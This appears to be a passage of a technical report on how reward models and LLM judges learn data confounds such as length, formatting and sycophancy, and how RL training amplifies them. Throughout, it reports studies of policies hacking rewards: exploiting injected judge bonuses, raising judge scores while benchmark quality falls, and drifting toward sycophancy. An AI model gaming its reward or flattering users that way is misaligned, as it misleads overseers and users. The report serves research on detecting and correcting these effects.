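# Which data confounds reinforcement learning amplifies in reward models and LLM judges

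## Reward models, LLM judges and what amplification means

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, which is higher for responses people are more likely to prefer. An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that grades responses, either by following instructions in its prompt or after training for the task. Developers use both in reinforcement learning to train other language models on work that no simple program can check, such as medical advice, summaries or essays. The model being trained, called the policy, writes responses, the reward model or judge scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely.

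A judge's score is only a proxy for quality. In the data used to build a judge, good answers tend to share features that do not make them good, such as greater length or more headings. These features are confounds. If a judge rewards a confound itself, a policy can raise its score by producing more of it. Some policies take this to extremes, but other features that judges reward barely change during training.

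### From comparisons to a reward

Length is a convenient confound to follow through the process. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. The team first fine-tuned a language model on answers people had written. Raters then ranked four to nine model answers for each of about 33,000 prompts, and a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons. The raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the labels contain a good deal of noise or honest disagreement.

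Suppose the longer answer wins 60 comparisons in 100 because longer answers more often include a step that the user needed. No rater cared about length, but each record holds only the prompt, the two answers and the winner, not the reason for the choice.

The usual way to turn such records into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which ties the probability of a preference to a difference in reward:

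$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two answers, $r$ is the reward, and the logistic function $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%; a lead of one point gives about 73%. To fit a reward model $r_\phi$ with parameters $\phi$, developers minimise the loss

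$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of comparisons, $y_w$ the winning answer, $y_l$ the losing one, and $\mathbb{E}$ an average. The loss shrinks as winners outscore losers. If answers came in just two lengths, a model that could see nothing but length would minimise it by scoring the long ones $\log(60/40) \approx 0.41$ points higher. A model that reads the whole text could credit the needed step instead, or split the credit between the step and the length. The data may not settle which. As Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, point out, many reward functions fit the same preferences, and collecting more comparisons of the same kind does not remove the ambiguity.

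The policy then trains on the fitted scores. Its standard objective is

$$\max_{\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of answers $y$ written by the policy $\pi_\theta$, which has parameters $\theta$. The second is the KL penalty. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the policy matches the starting policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and grows as the policy moves away from it. $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy near the text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops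 the policy from producing only a few high-scoring answers.

If the reward model gives long answers an extra 0.41 points, this objective rewards length whether or not the answer contains the needed step. The best policy under this objective reweights the starting policy's answers according to their reward, so $\beta$ limits how much the bonus can increase answer length.

### Kinds of judge

A scalar reward model returns only a number, while an LLM judge reads instructions and writes a verdict. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes judges that grade a single answer from judges that compare two and pick the better one. Either kind can also be given a reference solution. To supply a reward, a judge that compares answers needs another answer to compare with each of the policy's answers, such as a second one from the same policy.

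Much recent training uses rubrics, which split quality into criteria specific to each prompt. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a language model wrote 7 to 20 criteria per prompt. As Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) describe in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the judge marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the reward is the weight of the met criteria divided by the total weight. An answer that meets criteria of weights 5 and 2 but misses one of weight 3 earns 0.7. A criterion can also describe a fault and carry a negative weight, in which case the policy earns the credit by avoiding the fault.

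The biases a judge can have depend on how it evaluates answers. For example, a judge can favour the first answer only if it sees two. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* distinguishes two ways of judging exam answers. One is pairwise comparison, which is the source of the familiar evidence on answer order, length and judges that favour their own writing. The other is awarding points against fixed criteria.

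Rubric judges can have biases of their own, despite the contrast in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), because a new format can introduce new biases. A rubric judge often picks a score from a list of options, and *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), which tested six judges on four datasets, found that an option's position in the list affects which one the judge picks. A bias measured in one kind of judge therefore has to be tested again in another. In this report, "learned judge" means any of these judges, including a reward model, when it supplies the reward.

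### Ways to optimise against a score

In best-of-n, the policy writes $n$ answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score, without any training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses the formula $\log n - (n-1)/n$ for the resulting divergence from the starting policy, which is about 1.8 for $n = 16$. If the score depended only on length, best-of-16 would return the longest of sixteen ordinary answers from the starting policy. Reinforcement learning can produce answers longer than any the starting policy would write, because each update starts from the policy that the last one produced.

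Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* for simulated robots and video games. PPO compares the reward with a prediction from a second network, the value model, and makes the policy's choices more likely when the reward exceeds the prediction. It also clips each update: once a choice has become about 20% more or less likely than before, moving it further in the same direction no longer improves the objective. Clipping controls how fast the policy changes, and the KL penalty controls how far it moves in total from the reference model. According to *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), PPO runs four models at once: policy, reference, reward and value.

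*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which uses no value model. The policy generates a group of answers to the same prompt, 64 in that work, and each answer's advantage is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Answers with a positive advantage become more likely. Dividing by the standard deviation can amplify small biases. If a judge scores four equally good answers 0.49, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51 because it slightly favours length, the longest gets an advantage of 1.41, the same as it would get from scores of 0.3, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.7. When nothing else separates the answers, a slight preference therefore affects the advantages as much as a strong one. Some later variants drop the division. GRPO remains a common starting point, and the reinforcement learning stage of the open model in *Olmo 3* (2025) builds on it.

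Rafailov and colleagues' direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy without a separate reward model or sampling. It replaces the reward in the Bradley-Terry loss with $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ and trains the policy directly on the comparisons, raising the probability of winners relative to losers. A confound in the comparisons then reaches the policy without passing through a separate judge. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) showed experimentally that DPO and related methods over-optimise too.

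### Correlation, judge bias, amplification and reward hacking

"Length bias" can refer to any of four things, each of which can occur without the next. The first is a correlation in the data, where longer answers win comparisons more often. The second is judge bias, where the judge scores a longer answer higher than a shorter one of equal quality. The third is amplification, where the policy's answers get longer because it trained against that judge. The fourth is reward hacking, where the judge's score rises while true quality stays flat or falls.

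A correlation need not produce a judge bias of the same size. To measure a bias, an experimenter has to change the feature without changing the quality, as Zheng and colleagues did when they padded 23 answers with rephrased list items and checked whether judges preferred the padded versions. Comparing the scores of long and short answers mixes the effect of length with the effects of everything that accompanies it. *RATE* (2024) instead compares rewritten versions of an answer that differ in one attribute. For several leading reward models, this gave a much smaller effect of length than comparing long and short answers directly, which suggests that long answers scored well in good part because of their other attributes.

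A policy can also fail to learn to exploit a judge's bias. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately biased a judge by adding a fixed bonus to the score of any answer with a chosen feature: certain words, a phrase of blessing, self-praise or a particular layout. They tested each feature on an instruction-following dataset and a medical dataset. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight training runs. The exceptions were blessings on the instruction data and layout on the medical data. Wang and colleagues suspect that the policy produced those features too rarely in these two runs to learn from the bonus, and that much longer training might have changed the result.

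Answers do not always get longer when a learned judge supplies the reward. In *Autorubric* (2026), 50 training steps against a rubric judge cut the mean length of answers on held-out prompts from 1,097 to 733 tokens (word fragments), while the number with full marks rose from 21 to 30 of 81. This is evidence against a general rule that training lengthens answers. It does not show that a length bias went unexploited, because the experiment did not measure whether the judge favoured longer answers.

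Some features become more common during training because they make answers better. InstructGPT's answers obeyed explicit constraints, such as a limit of two paragraphs, more often than those of its base model, GPT-3, and human raters preferred them. Part of that gain may come from fine-tuning on human-written answers, but a reward that favours obeying the user should also have this effect, and that would not be hacking. Even a true confound can spread for a while as quality improves. Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human raters and trained smaller reward models on its labels. As they optimised against a small model, the large model's score first rose and later fell. A policy whose answers lengthen during the rise shows amplification without hacking, though the same policy may start hacking later in the run.

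Under a loose definition, reward hacking occurs when the score rises while quality falls. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses a stricter one, which requires that the proxy (the reward in use) correlate with true reward under the starting policy, and that optimising it leave true reward lower than where it started. In one run, Mahmoud and colleagues trained a policy on medical questions with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and tested it on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark. The benchmark score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the judge's score kept rising. This meets the loose definition but not the stricter one, because the policy still outperformed its starting point. Hacking also need not involve style, since the judge's errors in this run were mostly about content, such as giving full credit for half of a two-part criterion.

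*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy's reward and lowers the true one. For example, a robot should clean three rooms but gets reward only for the attic, so it earns more by cleaning the attic alone than by cleaning the other two. The paper proves that when every possible policy is open to the learner, hacking is ruled out only if the rewards are trivial or equivalent. Knowing that a proxy can be hacked therefore does little to predict which flaw a given policy will exploit. The size of the judge's preference is not enough to predict it either, because Wang and colleagues gave the same bonus in all eight runs and the policy exploited it in only six. We still need to explain why training amplifies some judge biases and leaves others alone.

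## Which features of preference data a reward model learns to favour

A policy can exploit a bias only if its judge has one, and a reward model gets its biases from preference data. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between the rewards of the two answers in a pair. If both answers use headings, a fixed bonus for headings cancels out, so the pair provides no information about how large that bonus should be. The model can learn about headings only from pairs in which one answer has them and the other does not, and those two answers usually differ in many other ways.

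### Why comparisons leave the reward open

If headings and accuracy always occur together, comparisons cannot show which one raters prefer, a problem that *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) calls "reward confusion". Data from different raters can sometimes separate the two. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) models each rater's reward as a weighted sum of hidden features of the answer. It proves that a learner can recover the features that matter if every rater uses all of them, no irrelevant feature influences every rater, and the answers and raters are varied enough. For example, if one rater likes headings and another likes jokes, the learner can keep only the features that influence both raters, but if every rater likes headings, it cannot distinguish them from a feature that matters.

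A taste shared by every rater may not be a bias. A reward model that favours headings because raters like them has learned their preferences correctly, and we can call this an error only if we have some standard of quality other than the raters' choices.

### When a confound earns weight

In real data, features usually go together only some of the time. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, worked out how much weight a confound receives in that case. They analysed DPO for a policy that scores answers by a weighted sum of features, which turns training into logistic regression on the differences between winner and loser. A reward model that scores answers by a weighted sum solves the same regression. When score differences are small, the best-fitting weights have a closed form, and with one real feature $c$ and one confound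 $s$ the weight that training adds to the confound is

$$w_s = \frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\Sigma_{cc}\,\mu_s - \Sigma_{cs}\,\mu_c}{\Sigma_{cc}\,\Sigma_{ss} - \Sigma_{cs}^2}$$

$\mu_c$ is the winner's average lead over the loser in the real feature, and $\mu_s$ is its average lead in the confound. $\Sigma_{cc}$ and $\Sigma_{ss}$ are the averages of the squared leads, $\Sigma_{cs}$ is the average of their product, and $\beta$ is DPO's penalty weight.

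The formula shows two ways a reward model can come to rely on the confound. Under mean spurious bias, preferred responses have more of the confound on average than rejected ones, so $\mu_s$ is not zero. Under correlation leakage, the confound is correlated with the real feature, so $\Sigma_{cs}$ is not zero and the confound takes over some of the real feature's predictive power. Moya and colleagues proved that if either condition holds, the confound generically gets nonzero weight.

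The weight on a confound can also be zero or negative. Suppose length is the confound, with $\Sigma_{cc} = \Sigma_{ss} = 1$, $\Sigma_{cs} = 0.5$ and $\mu_c = 0.4$. If winners lead in length by 0.2 on average, the numerator is $0.2 - 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0$ and length gets no weight, because its correlation with the real feature accounts for the whole lead. If the lead is 0.3, length gets a positive weight. If winners and losers have the same average length, the weight is negative, because longer answers tend to have more of the real feature and yet have no advantage.

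We should also expect a confound to get zero weight if raters choose by quality alone, in line with the Bradley-Terry model, and the reward model can measure quality exactly. So a confound gets weight when it helps predict which response raters prefer beyond what the model's measure of quality already predicts. This may happen because raters respond to the confound itself, or because the model measures quality poorly and the confound provides some of the missing information.

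Collecting more pairs from the same source does not help, since the averages in the formula stay the same. Moya and colleagues trained a small neural network on synthetic features and tested it on pairs in which the confound's relation to quality was reversed. Its accuracy stayed near 25% however much training data they added. They also trained a language model to choose between invented hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better, but irrelevant facts such as the building's age and the size of the lobby were correlated with quality in the training data. The model learned to use both the relevant and the irrelevant features. It chose the better hotel in 92% of ordinary test pairs, 74% when they suppressed the correlation, and 64% when they reversed it.

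Adding ties to the training data raised accuracy on the reversed pairs to 87%, with no loss on ordinary ones. A tie is a pair of nearly equal hotels with very different irrelevant facts and a winner picked at random. Because the winner is random, the model cannot use the irrelevant facts to predict it. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) also uses ties to measure how much a model relies on the confound. A model that ignores the confound gives both hotels in a tie the same score, so a larger average squared gap in score indicates greater reliance. Ties with large gaps were also the most useful for training. Adding 500 of them brought accuracy on reversed pairs to 92.1%, compared with 74.6% for 500 ties chosen at random. Both uses of ties require knowing which facts are irrelevant. The experimenters knew because they had invented the hotels, but nobody has a list of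 the irrelevant facts in natural preference data.

### Copied tastes and exaggerated ones

*DynaCF* (2026) points out that a longer winning answer does no harm if the reward model would still prefer it without the difference in length. Pairs of answers that differ in only one feature can reveal a judge's bias, but we also need human judgements of the same pairs to tell whether that bias matches human preferences or exaggerates them.

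Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, built such pairs for length, list structure, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (here, excessive agreement with the user). For each feature, they took 100 questions and had GPT-4o write answers. A language model rewrote each answer to add more of the feature, then rewrote the result to take it out again. The two rewrites formed the test pair, so both answers carried the side effects of rewriting. Three people judged each pair by majority vote. The team then tested four reward models, all trained on the Skywork collection of preference data, and three commercial LLM judges.

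The judges' skew, the share of pairs in which they preferred the version with more of a feature, was 89.5% for structure and 60.1% for verbosity. Their miscalibration, the share of evaluations in which they disagreed with the human majority, was 39.4% across the five features.

High skew alone is weak evidence of exaggeration, because skew measures how often a judge prefers a feature but not by how much. In the earlier data, longer answers win 60 comparisons in 100, and a reward model might learn from this a bonus of 0.41 points for length. It would then pick the longer answer every time two answers differ only in length, so its skew would be 100% even though it had reproduced the 60:40 odds exactly.

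Structure had the largest skew of the five features, but the reward models seem to have copied this preference more than amplified it. They favoured structured versions about as often as the human raters did, and miscalibration was lowest for this feature, at about 15%. That low figure mostly reflects the similar overall rates, since two judges who each independently picked the structured version 89.5% of the time would disagree on only about 19% of pairs.

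The reward models favoured jargon and vagueness, although people, on the whole, did not. Their miscalibration exceeded 50% for both features, meaning they disagreed with the human majority more often than they agreed. A model that only exaggerated a slight human preference for these features would still agree with the majority more often than not.

LLM judges preferred the sycophantic version about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. The reward models chose it about as often as people did, but they disagreed with the human majority on about 41% of pairs.

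Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked for the source in 2,500 pairs from the Skywork data. An answer won 65.5% of the time when it was the only structured one, and 54.4% when it was the only one with jargon. People liked jargon less in the rewritten pairs than the training data would suggest, which may have been because jargon in the training data came with other things that raters valued. The reward models seem to have learned to favour the jargon itself.

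Across the five features, the average correlation between having more of the feature and being preferred was +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for people, on the same rewritten pairs. This is good evidence that models and people diverge. The evidence that the training data caused the divergence is only correlational, because all four reward models learned from the same collection and the study had none trained on different data for comparison. Preference data can change these biases, whatever caused them. Fine-tuning on new pairs in which the answer with the feature always lost cut miscalibration by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon.

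### How little data it takes

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) counted how often formats appeared in several preference datasets and tested judges trained on them. For each format, they collected 200 answers that used it, removed the format, and recorded which version the judge preferred. One judge, the reward model FsfairX, was trained on a dataset of 700,000 pairs. The table compares its preferences with the format counts in that dataset.

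| Format | Share of chosen answers | Share of rejected answers | FsfairX prefers the version with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 2.40% | 1.74% | 95.5% |
| Lists | 14.99% | 10.77% | 68.5% |
| Links | 2.15% | 1.89% | 64.5% |
| Affirmative phrases ("Sure, ...") | 5.58% | 5.19% | 59.5% |
| Exclamation marks | 15.41% | 15.93% | 28.5% |
| Emojis | 0.49% | 0.61% | 15.0% |

FsfairX favours every format that is more common among chosen answers and disfavours the two that are more common among rejected ones. Emojis appear in only about one answer in 200, yet FsfairX prefers the version without them 85% of the time. A format's rarity doesn't reduce its bonus, because pairs in which neither answer uses it don't affect that bonus. If the answer with a feature is chosen in 60% of the pairs that differ in that feature, and nothing else separates the answers, the feature gets a bonus of 0.41 points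 whether it is rare or common.

A format's frequency in chosen and rejected answers does not always predict whether a model will favour it, or how consistently. Bold text and lists are both about 1.4 times as common in chosen answers as in rejected ones, but the preference for bold is far more consistent. Zephyr, a model trained with DPO on the UltraFeedback dataset, prefers exclamation marks 72% of the time, although they are slightly more common in the dataset's rejected answers. It disfavours bold text and emojis, although both are slightly more common in the chosen answers. Zhang and colleagues describe Zephyr's biases as consistent with its training data, but their own counts do not support this for these three formats.

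Their injection experiment gives stronger evidence, because it changes the data and keeps the rest of the training fixed. They removed every example with bold text or lists from a version of UltraFeedback, trained a reward model on the rest, and then added small numbers of pairs that were identical except that the preferred response used bold text or a list. With no added pairs, the reward model preferred lists 51% of the time. Adding pairs equal to 0.14% of the data raised this to 71.5%, and 0.7% raised it to 77.5%. For bold text, 0.7% raised the preference from 57.5% to 88%.

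The two answers in each of these pairs differ only in format, and the formatted one is always preferred, so a reward model can fit the pair only by rewarding the format. The cleaned data also contained no counterexamples. The experiment therefore shows how few pairs can be enough under favourable conditions, and more would probably be needed if they were messier, natural pairs. Some of the preference may come from the underlying language model, since the starting figure for bold text was 57.5% even though the cleaned data contained no bold text. On 200 pairs, however, that is only slightly higher than chance would often produce.

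The injected biases carried over to the policy's answers. Zhang and colleagues biased a reward model towards bold text and lists, then used it for best-of-n with up to 256 candidates. The share of selected answers with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%. Training had a larger effect. The starting policy used bold text in 0.37% of its answers. One round of DPO on its own answers, labelled by the biased reward model, raised this to 4.2%. Online DPO, which repeatedly samples new answers from the updated policy and has the reward model label them, raised it to 26.9% with the same number of labelled prompts. GPT-4 also judged the online policy's answers much better than the starting policy's, with an adjustment for length, so the spread of bold text is amplification without clear evidence of reward hacking. But GPT-4 also favours bold text, which makes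 it an unreliable judge here.

### Similar training, different biases

A reward model's biases evidently depend on its underlying language model as well as its preference data. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, three of which came from one training pipeline but were built on different language models. The test used questions that each reward model could answer correctly and added a wrong answer suggested by the user. The three related models favoured the user's wrong answer in 24%, 31% and 43% of cases, with the smallest model doing so most often. The other two did so in 58% and 63%. Perhaps a weaker underlying model is less able to recognise the right answer and so relies more on agreement with the user.

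Length bias reversed in several newer reward models. Fein and colleagues tested whether reward models preferred correct answers to school mathematics problems, in short and padded versions, over wrong ones. The oldest model, built on DeBERTa, chose the correct answer more often when it was padded. Several newer models chose it less often when it was padded, and could then prefer a concise wrong answer. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, which may have overcorrected. Under Moya and colleagues' formula, if curation evens out the lengths of winners and losers while longer answers still tend to have better content, the best fit gives length a negative weight. Nobody has tested whether this explains the reversal.

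Hedging had a more uniform effect. When the correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. When both answers were wrong, all five models preferred the confident one, although the hedged one would mislead a reader less.

Some of these biases have a simple form inside the reward model. Fein and colleagues reduced the length and hedging biases by removing a single direction from the model's internal activations. The same method failed for sycophancy because reducing agreement with users who were wrong also reduced agreement with users who were right or caused other losses. Agreeing with a user who is right is part of answering well, so the confound overlaps with a feature of good answers.

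### Traces of how the data was collected

Preference data also reflects where it came from, such as which models wrote the answers and who rated them. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) studied this in two collections of human preferences, PRISM and COMMUNITY. For each collection, they trained the same small reward model on 25 subsets, with each pair of answers appearing in 20 of them. They defined memorisation as the probability the model gives to the human's choice when trained on the pair, minus the probability when not trained on it. They then used regression to find which features of a pair were associated with high memorisation.

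In PRISM, where 21 language models wrote the answers, the strongest determinant of what the reward models learned was which model had written each answer. They learned to recognise the styles of models that people tended to prefer, and memorised the pairs in which a usually weaker model won. Favouring those styles is sensible on average, since the preferred models probably write better answers, but it leads the reward models to misjudge good answers from weak models. In COMMUNITY, one model wrote all the answers to each prompt, so the model's identity could not distinguish the preferred answer from the rejected one, and the raters' background stood out instead. The reward models did badly on unseen pairs from people with at most secondary education, nearly all of whom had joined in a second wave of recruitment, and memorised pairs from this group when they could.

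Fein and colleagues found that the scores of finished reward models also correlate with which language model an answer resembles. They compared each answer's reward with how much more probable the answer was under one language model than under a panel of others. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models. Neither study rewrote answers in another model's style while keeping the content fixed, so some of the apparent preference for style may be a preference for better content.

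The reward models also memorised easy pairs, in which the rater strongly preferred one answer, more than close pairs. For PRISM this is partly by design, because the training objective included preference strength, but the same pattern appeared in COMMUNITY, where the objective did not include it. On unseen pairs, the models relied too heavily on length and on whether an answer complied with the request.

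Most of the sycophancy features and specific response behaviours that Verhoeven and colleagues annotated made little difference to the reward models' performance. These are the best candidates for correlations that reward models ignore, but the evidence comes from a regression on features labelled by other language models, which explained only 39% and 33% of the variation in memorisation. A feature can also look unimportant because it seldom differs between the two answers in a pair. Sycophancy made little difference in these natural pairs, yet all five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested favoured a user's wrong answer in at least 24% of cases when the experimenters added one to the prompt.

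## When optimisation increases a favoured feature

Suppose a judge adds half a point to the score of any response that contains a heading. The frequency of headings after optimisation depends on how often the policy wrote them beforehand and on β, the weight of the KL penalty. The exact solution to the KL-regularised objective shows how these two factors combine.

### From a bonus to a frequency

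Take a single prompt and treat the probability of each response as a free choice, except that the probabilities must sum to one. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives, for every response $y$,

$$r(x,y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

where $\lambda$ is a constant that enforces the sum. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out this derivation. Solving for $\pi$ gives the best policy:

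$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

$Z(x)$ rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. The best policy weights each response by its probability under the starting policy times $\exp(\text{reward}/\beta)$.

If headings make no other difference to the reward, the half-point bonus multiplies the odds of a heading by $e^{0.5/\beta}$. With β = 0.25, this is $e^2$, or about 7.4. A policy that starts with headings in 20% of its responses (odds of 1 to 4) would then use them in about 65% (odds of about 1.85 to 1). The table applies the same bonus to other starting shares and values of β.

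| Share at the start | Share at β = 1 | Share at β = 0.25 | Share at β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 97% | 99% | over 99.99% |
| 20% | 29% | 65% | 99.98% |
| 0.1% | 0.16% | 0.7% | 96% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At β = 0.25 a feature that starts at 0.1% hardly spreads, but at β = 0.05 it becomes dominant. Only a feature that starts at exactly zero stays at zero whatever the penalty. Language models give almost any text a tiny probability, so few features start at exactly zero, but many are too rare for a training run ever to sample.

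### The covariance condition

Most features do make some other difference to the reward. For any feature $g(x,y)$, such as the number of words or the presence of a heading, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the exact change in its average from the formula above. (Their β is the inverse of the one here.)

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[g] = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left(g,\; e^{r/\beta}\right) \;\approx\; \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(g,\, r)$$

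The approximation holds when β is large compared with the differences in reward, because $e^{r/\beta}$ is then close to $1 + r/\beta$. It implies that optimisation initially increases a feature if the starting policy's responses with more of that feature tend to score higher than its other responses to the same prompt.

If a share $p$ of responses have a feature and the rest lack it, the feature's covariance with reward is $p(1-p)$ times the gap in average reward between the two groups. For headings, which 20% of responses have, the gap is 0.5, so the covariance is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.08. Dividing this by β = 0.25 gives a predicted rise of 32 percentage points, to 52%, but the exact answer is 65%. At β = 2.5, both methods give about 23%. The approximation is therefore better at predicting the direction of a change than its size.

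A feature that does not vary across the policy's responses has no covariance with the reward, so the reward cannot amplify it. An answer's position in a pairwise comparison is one example, because the evaluator, not the policy, chooses it. The relevant covariance is among responses to the same prompt, so a judge that favours French gives a policy no reason to write more French if the policy always replies in the user's language.

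A feature can spread even when the judge is unbiased. Suppose a reward measures quality perfectly, and responses with tables are half a point better on average because the policy writes tables when it has precise figures to report. Tables then spread exactly as headings did. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, found that amplification vanished when the feature and quality were no longer correlated. A feature that the judge favours can also become less common. If the judge adds 0.2 points for headings but responses with headings are otherwise 0.5 points worse, the net gap is −0.3, and at β = 0.25 headings fall from 20% of responses to about 7%.

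When β is small, even a slight bias has a large effect. Suppose half of the policy's answers start out long. The 0.41-point length bonus, which matches raters' 60:40 preference for long answers, raises that share to 60% at β = 1 but to 98% at β = 0.1, without any error in the reward model. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) reports that at β = 0.001 the best policy has effectively a single solution. At that setting, a reward advantage of 0.01 points multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring answer by about 22,000.

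GRPO divides rewards by the group's standard deviation, which can have the same effect as lowering β. A standard deviation of 0.1 makes rewards ten times larger relative to the KL penalty. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) shows how this division can let a small, bounded bonus dominate the advantages when every attempt in a group fails. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) attributes reward hacking in image generation to the same division, because reward models often give similar images nearly equal scores and the division magnifies the differences. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), removing the division improved the quality and variety of responses trained with a Bradley-Terry-style reward. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) also omits it and multiplies every centred reward by a fixed factor of 6, so near-ties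 produce small updates.

### From raters' bias to sycophancy

Shapira and colleagues use the covariance condition to explain why training on human preferences often makes models more sycophantic. They define sycophancy as endorsing a false belief that the user has stated or implied. The feature $A(x,y)$ is 1 if a response endorses the belief and 0 if it corrects it. A policy's sycophancy is the average of $A$ over prompts that contain a false belief.

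They assume training reaches the best policy for the KL-regularised objective. Sycophancy then rises if the covariance between $A$ and $e^{r/\beta}$, divided by $Z(x)$ and averaged over those prompts, is positive. For a single prompt under weak optimisation, this reduces to a mean-gap condition, which requires agreeing responses to earn more reward on average than correcting ones.

Strong optimisation can make a feature less common even when responses with that feature have the higher average reward, because the exponential gives the highest rewards most of the weight. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which every agreeing response earns 1 point, while correcting responses usually earn 0 and occasionally earn much more. Suppose one correcting response in ten earns 3 points, the rest earn 0, and half of all responses agree at the start. Agreeing responses have the higher average,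 1 against 0.3, and at β = 2 their share rises to 55%. Under stronger optimisation, at β = 0.5, their share falls to 15% because the 3-point corrections get most of the weight.

The next step links the gap in reward to the people who labelled the data. Shapira and colleagues summarise the comparisons between an agreeing response $y_1$ and a correcting response $y_0$ by the average log-odds that the agreeing response wins:

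$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y_1,\,y_0}\left[\log\frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0\mid x)}{1 - P(y_1 \succ y_0\mid x)}\right]$$

They prove that if the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters' preferences exactly, and the reward model has unlimited data and capacity, then $B(x)$ equals the gap in average reward. So when raters favour agreement in this sense, agreeing responses get higher reward on average, and weak optimisation increases agreement.

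$B(x)$ can be negative even when agreeing responses win most comparisons. Suppose 90% of agreeing responses each beat a correction 60% of the time, and the other 10% each win only 1% of the time. Agreeing responses then win 54% of comparisons overall, but their average log-odds are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09. Training on this reward would at first reduce sycophancy, even though raters chose the agreeing response more often than not.

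Why raters would favour agreement is less certain. They may prefer a response that feels supportive, or they may share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but do not test, that shared misconceptions have the strongest effect when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the responses. If so, independent labelling should reduce sycophancy. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that stressful working conditions may also change what raters prefer, a shared bias that could enter the reward in the same way. If the change persisted, collecting more labels would not average it out. So far this is only a hypothesis with a plan for testing it.

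### A penalty that cancels the gap

The same mathematics gives a correction. Shapira and colleagues look for the policy closest in KL divergence to the unconstrained best policy, among those that agree with false beliefs no more often than the starting policy. They prove that training on the reward $r(x,y) - \lambda(x) A(x,y)$ produces it, where

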